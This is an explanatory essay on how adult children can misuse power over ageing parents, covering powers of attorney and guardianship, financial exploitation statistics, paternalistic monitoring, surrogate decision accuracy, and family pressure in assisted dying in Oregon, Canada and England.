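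A parent under guardianship can lose the right to decide where to live, how to spend money and what medical treatment to have, and sometimes the right to vote or marry. AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, which lists these losses, recommends guardianship only as a last resort. State courts usually appoint relatives, so the guardian may well be the same son or daughter the parent would have chosen as agent under a power of attorney.

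In England, the Court of Protection appoints a deputy, the equivalent of a guardian. Deputies must report every year to the Public Guardian. According to a list of updated forms from the software company OneAdvanced (2026), the report covers the significant decisions they made, the people they consulted, and the parent's bank accounts, assets and debts. American guardians usually file similar reports with the court, which may also require a surety bond, a kind of insurance that repays the parent if the guardian steals.

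| | Power of attorney | Guardianship or deputyship |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the child | The parent | A judge |
| When | While she has capacity | After she has lost it |
| When it takes effect | On signing or registration, or later if she prefers | When the judge makes the order |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless someone complains | The court or a public agency, usually every year |
| How it can end early | She cancels it, or a court removes the agent | The court ends it or replaces the guardian |

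A power of attorney lets a parent choose who manages her money, but it relies heavily on her judgement of one person, perhaps made years before she needs the help. Guardianship provides regular checks, but it is slower and more expensive, and a stranger may decide how she lives.

### How a child takes the money, and who could notice

Irene, the invented widow who signed a power of attorney for her son Paul at 81, had stopped reading her bank statements by 85. Suppose Paul is dishonest. He already has her bank card and password. He uses the card to pay for his petrol, then his phone bill, and then takes £400 a month, which he regards as payment for his trouble or an advance on his inheritance. Two years later, acting as Irene's agent, he signs her house over to himself. He tells her niece Anna that visits upset Irene, and he has Irene's post sent to his address. Other children isolate the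 parent before they take anything.

Paul's methods are typical. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) analysed reports of suspected exploitation from banks and other firms. According to its *Elder Financial Exploitation*, thieves whom the victim trusted often already had access to the victim's account. They transferred money to themselves, wrote themselves cheques, used the victim's card or paid their own bills from the account, and made little or no effort to disguise the theft.

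| Step | Registration | Accounts filed with a court or agency | Bank checks and holds | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul gains access | Can catch a forged or invalid document | Too early | May notice a new joint account or change of address | Can refuse to go along, if both must sign |
| He makes gifts to himself | No | Yes, up to a year or more late | May notice unusual payments | Yes, if both must approve payments or the other agent sees the statements |
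| He transfers the house | No | Yes, but perhaps after the transfer | Unlikely, since no money leaves the account | Yes, if both must sign |
| He isolates Irene | No | Rarely, unless an official visits her | Only if staff notice her absence | Perhaps, if the other agent insists on seeing her |

Registration checks the document but not what Paul does afterwards. It would catch him if he had forged Irene's signature, or if the person certifying the form had seen that she did not understand it. Because her document is genuine, registration helps him by giving banks good reason to accept his instructions. It does at least give Anna an agency to complain to.

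If Paul were a deputy, his annual report would have to account for the £400 a month. He could lie, but he would have to invent expenses that matched the bank records, and he would risk losing his position if an official asked for receipts. Irene could have set up a similar private check by requiring Paul, in her power of attorney, to send accounts to Anna or an accountant every year.

Banks can act soonest because they see the payments. *Scammers Exposed* (Gunther, 2025), testimony to a US Senate committee by the director of AARP's programme for banks, describes two ways to involve another person. A customer can name a trusted contact for the bank to call if something looks wrong, or give someone read-only access, which lets them see the account but not withdraw from it. If Irene had given Anna read-only access at 81, Anna could have seen the petrol payments in the first month.

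A bank that suspects theft may still be unable to stop the payment. Gunther told the senators that almost all American states let investment firms delay suspicious transactions while they investigate, but only about half have extended this to banks and credit unions. In the other states, a 1989 federal rule on how quickly banks must make funds available limits such delays because it has no exception for suspected fraud. She also cited a 2018 Virginia Tech study of more than 2,000 front-line staff, which found that those who had taken AARP's training saved customers 16 times as much money as those who had not. That result covers all exploitation, including scams by strangers. A cashier can more easily question an old man wiring his savings abroad than question a son who is using a valid power of attorney to pay a household bill. FinCEN also found that thieves and scammers tended to avoid bank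 staff by using cash machines and digital payments.

A second agent helps most if the parent requires the two to act jointly, meaning both must agree to every decision. Many parents instead let either agent act alone, which is more convenient but doesn't stop one of them from misusing the money. Two agents can also be dishonest together. The Office of the Public Guardian describes a case in which a local authority reported several agents for neglecting a parent's care and making large gifts from her money. Bank records showed that she was in debt, and she had suffered serious injuries. The agents had failed to provide accounts. The court cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy.

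Honest joint agents can also cause trouble by delaying decisions. In the agency's other example, a care home served an eviction notice because nobody had paid its fees. The investigators found no theft. The agents had been discussing whether to sell the parent's house or defer payment against its value, but they found the decision overwhelming and took longer than they had intended.

### How much children take

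No American source directly measures how much money children take from their parents. AARP's 2023 estimate and FinCEN's 2024 analysis come closest, but they give opposite impressions of whether relatives or strangers are the bigger threat.

AARP estimated that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. It attributed $20.3 billion (72 percent) to people the victim knows, including relatives, friends and paid carers, and $8 billion to strangers. FinCEN counted 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023, covering about $27 billion in suspicious activity. About 80 percent of the reports concerned scams by strangers, and about 20 percent concerned theft by someone the victim trusted. The similarity of the two totals is a coincidence, because FinCEN's includes attempted payments and some double counting.

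Most of the disagreement comes from how AARP adjusted for unreported cases. It calculated that 87.5 percent of victims of people they know never tell the authorities, compared with a third of victims of strangers. If AARP scaled up the reported losses at those rates, it counted each reported dollar taken by someone the victim knew as eight dollars, and each dollar taken by a stranger as $1.50. On that basis, the reported losses would be about $2.5 billion to people the victim knew and $5.3 billion to strangers. So strangers probably take more of the money that victims report, as in FinCEN's data, and the conclusion that known people take more depends on the assumed rates of non-reporting.

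That assumption is plausible, because parents often protect their children, but it is uncertain. If a quarter of victims who knew the thief reported the theft, rather than an eighth, the estimated losses to known people would halve to about $10 billion, still more than the $8 billion estimated for strangers. AARP lists earlier estimates of total losses that range from $2.9 billion to $273.5 billion.

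FinCEN gives more detail about who the thieves are. Its analysts read a selection of the reports by hand and found that adult children committed nearly 40 percent of the thefts, more than any other group, followed by professional carers. The children tended to live near the parent, even when they stole by digital payment. The median report of theft by a trusted person involved $23,762. The average was $98,863, raised by two reports of more than $2 million each. If children took 40 percent of AARP's $20.3 billion, they would take about $8 billion a year, as much as all strangers together. That figure is a guess, because it applies a share of cases to a sum of money from a different source.

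Banks seem to report only a small part of the theft. FinCEN's 20 percent comes to about 31,000 reports in a year. In Acierno and colleagues' survey, 5.2 percent of Americans aged 60 and over said a relative had financially abused them in the past year, which would be at least 3 million people today. Banks filed about one report for every hundred people who would say a relative had done this. Many of the cases that banks don't report must involve small sums, since they don't have to report suspicious transactions that total less than $5,000.

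### Investigations per thousand registered powers

England and Wales have the best official figures on powers of attorney, because agents there must register the documents. The register held 10,620,245 powers of attorney at the end of March 2026, up from 3 million in 2017–18. The table compares the year's complaints and investigations with that total.

| 2025–26 | Number | Per 1,000 registered powers |
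|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the Public Guardian | 13,183 | 1.24 |
| Investigations accepted | 3,645 | 0.34 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action | About 390 | 0.04 |

The Public Guardian therefore accepted about one investigation for every 2,900 registered powers. Official intervention is rare compared with the number of families who have signed these documents, but abuse may be more common than investigations.

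Many registered powers give a child little chance to steal, because they belong to healthy people of 60 whose children have never used them or because they cover only health decisions. Many parents register both kinds, so there are fewer parents than documents. If one registered power in ten belonged to a parent who had lost capacity, the rate of investigations among those powers would be up to 3.4 per thousand. The agency does not publish the real proportion. A few of the investigations concern court-appointed deputies, who are not on the register of powers, so leaving out those cases would lower the rate.

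An investigation also does not mean that an agent committed abuse. The agency took no further action in 82 percent of the investigations it closed during the year, either because the investigation had resolved the problem or because there was no evidence for the complaint. The other 18 percent led to court action or a milder measure, such as asking the agent for revised accounts.

The number of investigations also depends on the agency's rules. Concerns rose by 17 percent in 2025–26, but accepted investigations fell from 3,823 to 3,645, partly because staff filtered complaints more strictly. So a fall in the ratio could mean stricter filtering rather than fewer children misusing their parents' money. Only about a third of the previous year's concerns fell within the agency's legal powers, according to *Investigations at OPG* (2026), a post on its blog. Many of the rest may have been well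 founded but were matters for the police or a local authority.

Unreported cases matter most for judging how common abuse is. Paul's thefts would appear in these figures only if Anna, a bank or a care home complained. The average investigation then took 198 working days, more than nine months, against a target of 70 and up from 138 the year before.

### Guardianship in the United States

Although courts supervise American guardians, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2016 that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. Officials in six states could not give the office reliable figures on abuse, and often did not know the ages of the people under guardianship. They and other experts thought that financial exploitation was among the most common types of abuse.

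The number of guardianships is uncertain. The best national estimate is 1.3 million open cases, but it rests on reports from selected states. The National Center for State Courts' *Limitations of "official" statistics* notes that few states report complete figures, and that some cannot separate guardianships of old people from those of children or younger adults. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) give one reason in *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context*. Court computer systems track a lawsuit until the judge decides it, but in a guardianship the court should start supervising the guardian after that decision. Some states mark the case "closed" on the day the judge appoints the guardian.

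The evidence on whether relatives or professionals are the worse guardians is anecdotal. The Government Accountability Office chose eight proven cases as illustrations, of which two involved relatives and six involved professionals or their assistants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse*. Some of the officials and experts whom Teaster and colleagues interviewed said that relatives were the guardians in most of the suspected frauds that came under investigation. Courts mostly appoint relatives, so this could be true even if a professional were more likely to steal than a relative.

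Teaster and colleagues also cite a study of adult protective services, the agencies that investigate reported abuse, in six states. It found that exploitation was more likely to occur through a power of attorney than through a guardian. Court supervision of guardians may explain the difference, but powers of attorney are also probably far more common. Without knowing how many of each exist, nobody can tell which arrangement makes it easier for a dishonest child to exploit a parent.

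Some courts track their guardianship cases. Washoe County's *Summary Monthly Adult Guardianship Case Status Report* (2025), from Nevada, lists 856 adult cases in July 2025, 799 of which had been decided and were awaiting review. It also tracks whether guardians have arranged bonds and blocked trusts, which are trusts that guardians generally cannot withdraw money from without the court's permission. Tracking cases statewide is harder. Florida's new database held 6,478 active cases with professional guardians, but OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office, could identify the guardian in only 56 percent of them, and the status of required reports was missing for many.

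### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The English reforms mostly make it easier to complain about a bad agent and quicker to remove one. The Public Guardian opened an online service for raising concerns in October 2025. In December it worked with the finance, telecoms and water regulators to publish a guide to powers of attorney and court orders for staff in regulated industries, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *OPG publishes guidance on supporting customers* (2025). Bank staff who read it may be quicker to spot an agent who exceeds his authority, but they may also be quicker to accept a valid document from Paul.

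The agency's lawyers now often contact an agent before going to court and ask him to agree to an order or step down. Cases settled this way took an average of 72 working days from the lawyers' receipt of the file to the final order, compared with 161 for others, though the agreed cases may have been simpler. When care home fees go unpaid, the agency now asks the agents to act before it opens a full investigation. This suits families like the one that took too long to decide about the house, but it also warns agents who are stealing.

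The government is also preparing a new registration service under the Powers of Attorney Act 2023, which provides for identity checks. In July 2026 the agency was still working towards live tests. The checks should make it harder to forge a power of attorney, but they will not stop a child from misusing a genuine one.

American changes are piecemeal because each state writes its own guardianship law. Utah and Kansas passed guardianship legislation in 2025, and Colorado and Idaho considered reforms, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*. In her 2025 testimony, Gunther suggested that Congress could let financial institutions nationwide hold suspicious payments while they investigate. This would give a bank time to call a parent's trusted contact before a large transfer went through, but it would not help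 if the only trusted contact was the son making the transfer.

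## When children override a parent's wishes for the parent's good

Paul, the invented son who stole from his mother Irene, could have left her money alone and still taken away much of her control over her life. Suppose that when she is 84 he hides her car keys because she has twice scraped the gatepost. He puts a camera in her kitchen to check on her from work, and at the surgery he answers the doctor's questions before she can. After a fall, he tells her that she is moving into a care home. She objects every time, and he goes ahead because he is frightened for her. This is paternalism, which means overriding a person's wishes for what one takes to be that person's good.

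Paternalism is probably the most common way well-meaning children misuse their power, but it hardly shows up in surveys of elder abuse. Interviewers ask about physical violence, insults, neglect and financial exploitation, and a mother whose daughter chose her care home without consulting her could truthfully answer no to all of them. Some cases would meet WHO's definition of abuse because they cause distress within a relationship of trust, though few of the families would call them abuse.

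Children rarely have legal authority to override a parent who can still make the decision. In Britain, for example, the licensing agency, not the family, decides whether a person with dementia may keep driving. Paul gets his way because he can lift the suitcase, phone the care home and keep arguing after Irene is tired.

### Who decides

The psychologist Victor Cicirelli distinguished between autonomous, shared and paternalistic decisions in family care. If an 83-year-old man with worsening eyesight gives up driving at night after seeing his optician, the decision is autonomous. If he and his daughter agree that he will drive only to the local shops, it is shared. If she sells the car while he is in hospital, it is paternalistic. A father who asks his daughter to pick his hearing aid is still exercising his autonomy, because he chose to hand over the decision and can take it back.

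*Older Adults' Self‐Care and Family Caregiver Contribution in Multiple Chronic Conditions* found similar arrangements in interviews with older people and their carers. A 74-year-old mother, a retired nurse, made her own medical decisions and kept her daughter informed. In other pairs, the child made all the health decisions with the parent's agreement, because the child had medical training or the parent trusted them. Some pairs disagreed about who was in charge. A daughter may sincerely describe a decision as shared when her mother thinks she had no say in it.

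Most adult children say they do not take over their parents' decisions. *A comparison of adult-child and spousal cancer caregivers' participation in medical decisions* asked carers about the decision they remembered most clearly. Of the adult children, 17.2 percent said they had been the main decision-maker, compared with 11.2 percent of spouses, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. Children were more likely than spouses to take the lead in challenging doctors. That may serve a parent well if the child is pressing for something the parent wants, but the carers' answers can't show whether this was the case.

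When a parent resists, children often attribute it to the parent's character. Allison Heid, Steven Zarit and Karen Fingerman asked middle-aged Americans whether their parents insisted on things, resisted advice or persisted in their own ways, which families tend to call stubbornness, and most reported some of this behavior. In *Difficulties in Caring for the Older Adults*, a Brazilian carer called a man "very stubborn" about eating, washing and going out in the sun. People rarely call a 40-year-old stubborn for skipping a shower. Still, an old man who stops washing may be depressed or in the early stages of dementia, and a son who dismisses it as his father's choice could miss an illness.

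### Cameras and trackers

Cheap monitoring devices let a child in another town see when a parent gets up, goes out or opens the fridge. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) compared the views of ten American mothers and one adult child of each. The mothers lived alone and received food from Meals on Wheels, which delivers to people who have trouble leaving home. Its staff invited only women who showed no sign of cognitive decline. Interviewers met mothers and children separately and described three devices to each.

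| Open to using it, now or later | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sensors that record activity in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera running 24 hours a day | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a device, the child favoured it and the mother did not. Every mother could explain in her own words what information each device collected, who would see it and how, though all ten children said their mother would not understand how the devices worked. Seven children thought it was unimportant for their mother to fully understand the devices, and nine were confident that they could talk her into accepting them.

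The mothers had only just heard the descriptions and could ask questions, so the interviews don't show that they would remember a camera was there a month later. But the descriptions resembled those that researchers and doctors use to obtain informed consent, so the mothers could have made the decision themselves, and their children had underestimated them.

Three of the children were already thinking of installing a camera, and all three said it would not affect their mother's privacy. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy. The two generations defined privacy in much the same way but disagreed about how much of it a camera would take away. One mother said she would be afraid to break her diet at the fridge in front of a camera. Most of the mothers worried about keeping a romance private, and one told the interviewer that she was in love. A daughter who wants a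 camera to detect falls may never consider these concerns.

Some mothers liked the idea of a location tracker because they would feel safer going out alone in neighbourhoods they thought dangerous. A tracker can therefore give a parent more freedom, depending on what the child does with the information. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older people feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving home, and they wanted to be able to turn the monitoring off. An off switch lets a mother withdraw her consent, but it also makes the device less useful in an emergency, since she may turn it off for a visitor and forget to turn it on again.

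Ten families from one American city are too few to give reliable percentages, and none of them was using the devices. Children in other studies had more doubts. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* describes interviews with adults without siblings who lived far from their parents. One compared constant monitoring to boarding school, and many thought a parent's wishes should come before considerations such as health. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable when he saw her changing her clothes.

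### How well children know what a parent wants

Children who override a parent often believe they know what the parent really wants, or would want if able to think clearly. Doctors rely on the same belief when a patient loses capacity and they ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to make the decision the patient would have made.

Researchers test surrogates by asking patients whether they would want treatment in imaginary scenarios, such as a stroke followed by a coma, and having the surrogates separately guess the patients' answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those who were simply next of kin.

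Accuracy of 68 percent is better than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions, but that comparison is too easy because most people give the same answer in some of these scenarios. In one American survey, 75 percent of adults would not have wanted to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who guessed "no" for everyone would have been right 75 percent of the time.

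The same three researchers tested a rule of this kind in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). It assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and not otherwise. Although the rule considered only the patient's prognosis, it predicted patients' wishes correctly in 78.5 percent of cases, about as often as surrogates who knew the patient personally (78.4 percent). The surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier.

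A study with a similar title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows how high agreement can mean very little. Surrogates correctly predicted whether 96 percent of patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 percent of surrogates said they would. If each surrogate had been guessing for a random patient, they would still have matched 95.1 percent of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Researchers use a statistic called kappa to measure how much of the remaining gap people close:

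kappa = (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) = 0.18

When asked whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial, a question on which opinions varied much more, surrogates were correct about 49 percent of the time. Kappa was −0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

One reason for the errors is that relatives tend to assume the patient wants what they would want themselves, as Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) note in *I Wish I Knew*. The assumption is correct when parent and child want similar things, so a daughter may guess correctly for years without realizing that she is relying on her own preferences. Some relatives choose what they think is good for the patient instead of trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent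 of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences.

Relatives may also have different priorities from patients. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88.1 percent of patients prioritized independence in daily activities, compared with 65.1 percent of their relatives. Longer life mattered to 37.2 percent of patients and 51.5 percent of relatives. If children differ from their parents in the same way, a son who moves his mother somewhere safer may be acting on his own priorities at the expense of hers.

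### Does talking about it help?

Parents can write down their wishes to guide their children, but a randomised trial found that written directives did not help surrogates predict what patients wanted. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, studied 401 outpatients aged 65 and over and the surrogates they had chosen, of whom 62 percent were spouses and 29 percent children. Some surrogates predicted the patient's choices without help. Others first read a directive that the patient had written about either particular illnesses or general values, and some of these also discussed it with the patient. None of these methods made the predictions significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. Where the patient had never written a directive before, discussion did make surrogates feel that they understood the patient better, which may do harm if it makes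 a child more willing to overrule a parent.

Other studies are more encouraging about conversation. In one described in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of correctly predicting the patient's wishes. But families who have such conversations probably know each other better anyway, a difference that random assignment removes. Videos may do more than documents. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a review of newer tools, found that they improved agreement about the goals of care in the short term, but the improvement did not reliably last.

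Clayton and colleagues reviewed 34 articles on dementia. In the studies that reported agreement, surrogates' median accuracy was 71 percent, close to the earlier figure. In one study, surrogates correctly predicted whether the person would want residential care in 79.5 percent of cases when the person had no cognitive impairment, but in only 62.5 percent when they did. Another study found that carers generally knew which values mattered to a person with dementia but underestimated their importance on 16 of 24 items.

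There is much less evidence on everyday decisions than on resuscitation, and much of it comes from spouses. Studies of sons and daughters alone are small. *Project, Persuade, and Protect* (Hahne, Buenger and colleagues, 2023) compared the views of 38 parents with the predictions of two of each parent's children. A daughter may also know her mother's feelings about the garden far better than her mother's views on ventilators. In several studies, doctors predicted patients' choices even less accurately than relatives did, so letting doctors decide would not solve the problem.

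### When overriding is justified

The case for overriding a parent is strongest when the parent no longer has the capacity to decide and the danger is serious. A man with dementia who leaves the gas on every week has not chosen to risk an explosion, because he doesn't know he is doing it. A parent who drives unsafely may kill a pedestrian. Taking the keys to protect other people is not paternalism, and it can be right even if the parent understands the danger.

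Family carers interviewed for *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* generally supported the person's autonomy until serious risks or behavioural problems appeared. Safety often took priority after an injury or a visit from the police. The carers found these decisions stressful and exhausting. Although a fall frightens a family, it does not show that the parent cannot understand the risk of another one.

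The main objection to overriding a parent's wishes is that adults are entitled to take risks. Robert Perske, writing about disabled people in the 1970s, called this the dignity of risk. Similarly, under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. A widow who would rather risk lying on her kitchen floor for a night than live in a care home is weighing safety against the life she wants, as people do at any age. Her daughter is also not a neutral judge. If her mother moves, the daughter can sleep with her phone off, and she can easily mistake her wish for that relief for concern about her mother's good.

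Research on how well relatives predict a parent's wishes strengthens this objection. If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, "she would really want this" is a poor reason to overrule a mother who can say what she wants. While a parent has the capacity to decide, a child may argue, nag and refuse to help with a plan the child thinks is dangerous, but only a threat to other people justifies overriding the parent's decision. Once the parent loses capacity, someone else has to decide, but the parent's past and present wishes should still limit the choice. A father who forgets to turn off the gas, for instance, may not have to move if a device can shut it off.

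### Helping a parent decide

Supported decision-making is an alternative to taking over. The parent still makes the decision, and someone they trust helps them understand the options and express a choice. This approach has become prominent because of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* lists techniques for supporting people with dementia, including offering fewer options, using short sentences, allowing plenty of time and reminding the person of what they have already heard. For example, instead of asking her mother where she would like to live, a daughter might take her to see two places on the same morning and ask which she preferred.

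The daughter in that example has already decided that her mother will move. Whoever picks the options has a good deal of power over the result, and nine of the ten children in Berridge and Wetle's study were sure of their ability to persuade. To support her mother's decision properly, the daughter would have to offer staying put as a choice and accept it if her mother chose it.

There is reasonable evidence that people with dementia can take part in decisions about their care. Daly, Bunn and Goodman (2018), in *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings*, reviewed 19 studies and found that people with cognitive impairment often wanted to help make decisions about their everyday care and were able to. Whether decision-making support leads to better decisions is less certain. According to *Decision-Making Support for People With Alzheimer's Disease*, the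 proposed techniques are based largely on experimental tasks and still need testing in clinics.

*Project DECIDE II*, a randomised trial whose protocol appeared in 2025, will test support for people with dementia who live at home and are planning their future care. The researchers will measure whether more people complete valid directives, whether the burden on relatives falls, and whether relatives become better at predicting the person's preferences. Ditto's trial gives most reason to doubt the last of these outcomes.

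Even without those results, a child loses little by trying support first. A daughter can explain the danger to her father and still take his keys that afternoon if he cannot understand it. If she sells the car before asking him, she may never learn that he was ready to give it up.

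## Family pressure and the fear of being a burden in assisted dying

In assisted dying, a clinician supplies or gives a drug that ends a patient's life at the patient's request. Unlike a move into a care home, it cannot be reversed. Oregon has allowed it since 1997 and Canada since 2016. In both places the patient must be capable of making the decision, and relatives cannot make the request for them. The concern is that a dependent parent may ask to die because a child pressures them or because they fear being a burden to the child.

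A dying parent may ask for assisted death because of family pressure or because she feels like a burden. Suppose Ruth, who is 84, has terminal cancer, and her daughter Helen has moved in to nurse her. If Helen tells Ruth every evening that she is about to lose her job because of the caregiving and asks whether Ruth has spoken to the doctor yet, that is pressure, and it makes a request invalid. But Helen might never complain, and Ruth might ask to die because she hears her daughter doing the laundry at four in the morning. Researchers call this self-perceived burden, the feeling that one's need for care weighs on others, and it does not disqualify her. If a doctor asked whether anyone was pushing her, Ruth could truthfully say yes in the first case and no in the second.

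### How many patients name burden as a reason

In Oregon, 159 of the 400 people (39.8 percent) who died under the Death with Dignity Act in 2025 had a recorded concern about being a burden on family, friends or carers, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026). The share was 41.3 percent in 2024 and 47.1 percent from 1998 to 2023. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 16,499 deaths in 2024 and separates people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable from a much smaller group whose natural death was not.

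| Recorded concern or source of suffering | Oregon, 2025 (400 deaths) | Canada, 2024, death foreseeable (15,767) | Canada, 2024, death not foreseeable (732) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of enjoyable or meaningful activities | 89.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Loss of autonomy or independence | 89.0% | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| Loss of dignity | 65.0% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Poor pain control, or concern about it | 37.0% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
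| Burden on family, friends or carers | 39.8% | 48.4% | 50.3% |

The Canadian percentages come to about 8,000 people in one year. Neither report shows how many of the patients had children. Many must have been thinking of a husband or wife, since 43.5 percent of the Oregon patients were married.

Clinicians, not patients, fill in the forms that record why someone chose assisted dying. In Oregon, the prescribing doctor goes through a fixed list of seven concerns after the patient's death and ticks yes, no or don't know for each. The state counts "don't know" as no. In Canada, the doctor or nurse practitioner reports the patient's sources of suffering. The forms therefore record what a clinician believed or remembered about the patient's motives. BioEdge (2026), a bioethics news site, adds that Oregon destroys the source records after each annual report, so nobody can check the answers against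 them.

A change in another category on Canada's assisted dying form shows how unreliable clinicians' answers can be. *Latest data confirm MAiD has gone from exceptional to routine*, a commentary from the Christian think tank Cardus, notes that in 2024 clinicians reported emotional distress or fear in almost 58 percent of cases where natural death was foreseeable, up from about 39 percent in 2023. Clinicians probably filled in the form differently, since dying patients are unlikely to have become so much more distressed within a year, but Cardus sees the rise as dramatic growth in social suffering.

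Feeling like a burden was the only source of suffering recorded in fewer than five Canadian cases, and one of only two sources in 18. These low counts are weak evidence that burden is rarely the main reason. Patients must be suffering from an illness or decline to qualify, so clinicians will nearly always have another source to record. The form also does not rank the sources. Ruth's doctor might tick six boxes without recording that Ruth would have waited for a natural death if Helen had been getting enough sleep.

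Health Canada also found that, among patients whose deaths were foreseeable, those whose forms listed being a burden had an average of 6.8 sources of suffering, compared with 5.1 for the others. Being a burden is itself one of those sources, and without it the average falls to 5.8, so these patients had only slightly more sources of suffering otherwise.

### What patients say about feeling a burden

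Interviews with patients are better evidence of motive than doctors' reports. In *Oregonians' Reasons for Requesting Physician Aid in Dying*, Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2009) asked people seeking an assisted death to rate their reasons. Wanting to control the circumstances of death and worrying about losing independence were among the most important, which broadly matches what Oregon's doctors report.

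Feeling like a burden is also common among terminally ill people who never ask for an assisted death. *Burden to Others and the Terminally Ill* (Chochinov et al., 2007) found that the feeling was associated with depression, hopelessness and fatigue, but not with how physically dependent the patient was. If that is right, some patients who need little help feel like a great burden, and a night nurse might not be enough to change Ruth's mind. The study could not show whether hopelessness makes people feel like a burden or the other way round.

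A parent can also be wrong about what a child feels. Children who care for a parent do lose money, sleep and health, but more than half of those who regularly helped a parent told Pew that helping had improved the relationship. Children often misjudge what their parents want, and Ruth may be no better at guessing whether Helen wants this to end.

### Coercion and the lack of proven cases

In 2024, Canadian clinicians turned down 45 people whose requests for assisted dying were not voluntary and free from outside pressure, about one in 500 of the 22,535 requests. The report does not identify how many of the 45 were under pressure or who applied it. The true number of people who failed this requirement may be higher, because clinicians can stop an assessment once they find that a patient fails any one requirement.

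Oregon's summary has no category for coercion. Supporters of assisted dying often argue that nobody has ever proved a case of coercion there. In 1999 the *Oregonian* reported the best-known disputed case, that of Kate Cheney, who had cancer and a failing memory. A psychiatrist thought that her daughter was pressing for the prescription and that Cheney could not weigh the decision. A psychologist then judged her capable but noted that her family's wishes might have influenced her. She received the drug and died.

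The lack of proven cases is reassuring only if the authorities would have had a reasonable chance of proving coercion. Oregon has recorded 3,691 assisted deaths. Suppose relatives coerced one patient in a hundred, or about 37 people. If the authorities had a 20 percent chance of proving each case, the chance of proving none would be about one in 4,000 (0.8 to the power of 37). If they had a 4 percent chance, close to the share of elder abuse victims in the New York survey who became known to agencies, the chance of proving none would be 22 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be 69 percent.

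If relatives had coerced one patient in ten in Oregon, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of no proven cases, even if the authorities could prove just 1 percent of such cases. So the lack of proven cases there is good evidence that coercion is not common, but it is little help in judging whether coercion happens in one death in a hundred.

Coercion is probably hard to prove because the victim is dead, the only witness may be the person who applied the pressure, and many parents protect their children even from mild criticism. *Disturbing Data Analyzing Oregon's 2025 Death with Dignity Act Report* (2026), by Americans United for Life, a group that campaigns against assisted dying, reports that 44 percent of patients died with no health professional or volunteer present. Their absence may create an opportunity for coercion but is not evidence that it occurred, and these patients were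 less isolated than the figure suggests, since 92 percent were enrolled in hospice care.

### How the law looks for pressure

Most assisted dying laws require two clinicians to assess the patient separately. The table compares the rules in Oregon and Canada with those in the bill for England and Wales that members of Parliament rejected in September 2026.

| | Oregon | Canada | Rejected English and Welsh bill |
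|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults with six months or less to live | Adults with a serious, incurable condition and advanced decline, even if death is not near | Adults with six months or less to live |
| Who assesses the request | Two doctors | Two doctors or nurse practitioners | Two doctors, then a review panel |
| Waiting time | 15 days between spoken requests, unless the patient is likely to die sooner | None if death is foreseeable, otherwise at least 90 days for the assessment | At least seven days between the doctors' assessments, then usually 14 days after the panel's approval |

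A doctor who sees Ruth alone can ask about Helen, but has to notice if the answer sounds rehearsed, which is easier for a doctor who has known the family for years. In Oregon, the median doctor-patient relationship lasted four weeks in 2025, compared with nine weeks from 1998 to 2023. Of the 400 patients who died, doctors referred only two for a psychological or psychiatric assessment. Such an assessment mainly tests judgement, so it may not reveal that a patient with excellent judgement is afraid of her son.

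Canadian clinicians must report how they decided that a request for assisted dying was voluntary. They nearly always spoke to the patient, and many also spoke to relatives, consulted other professionals or read the medical records. In 21.2 percent of foreseeable deaths, about 3,300 cases, they relied on one source, which must usually have been the patient. Talking to the family may reveal a quarrel over money, but the relative who answers may also be the one applying the pressure.

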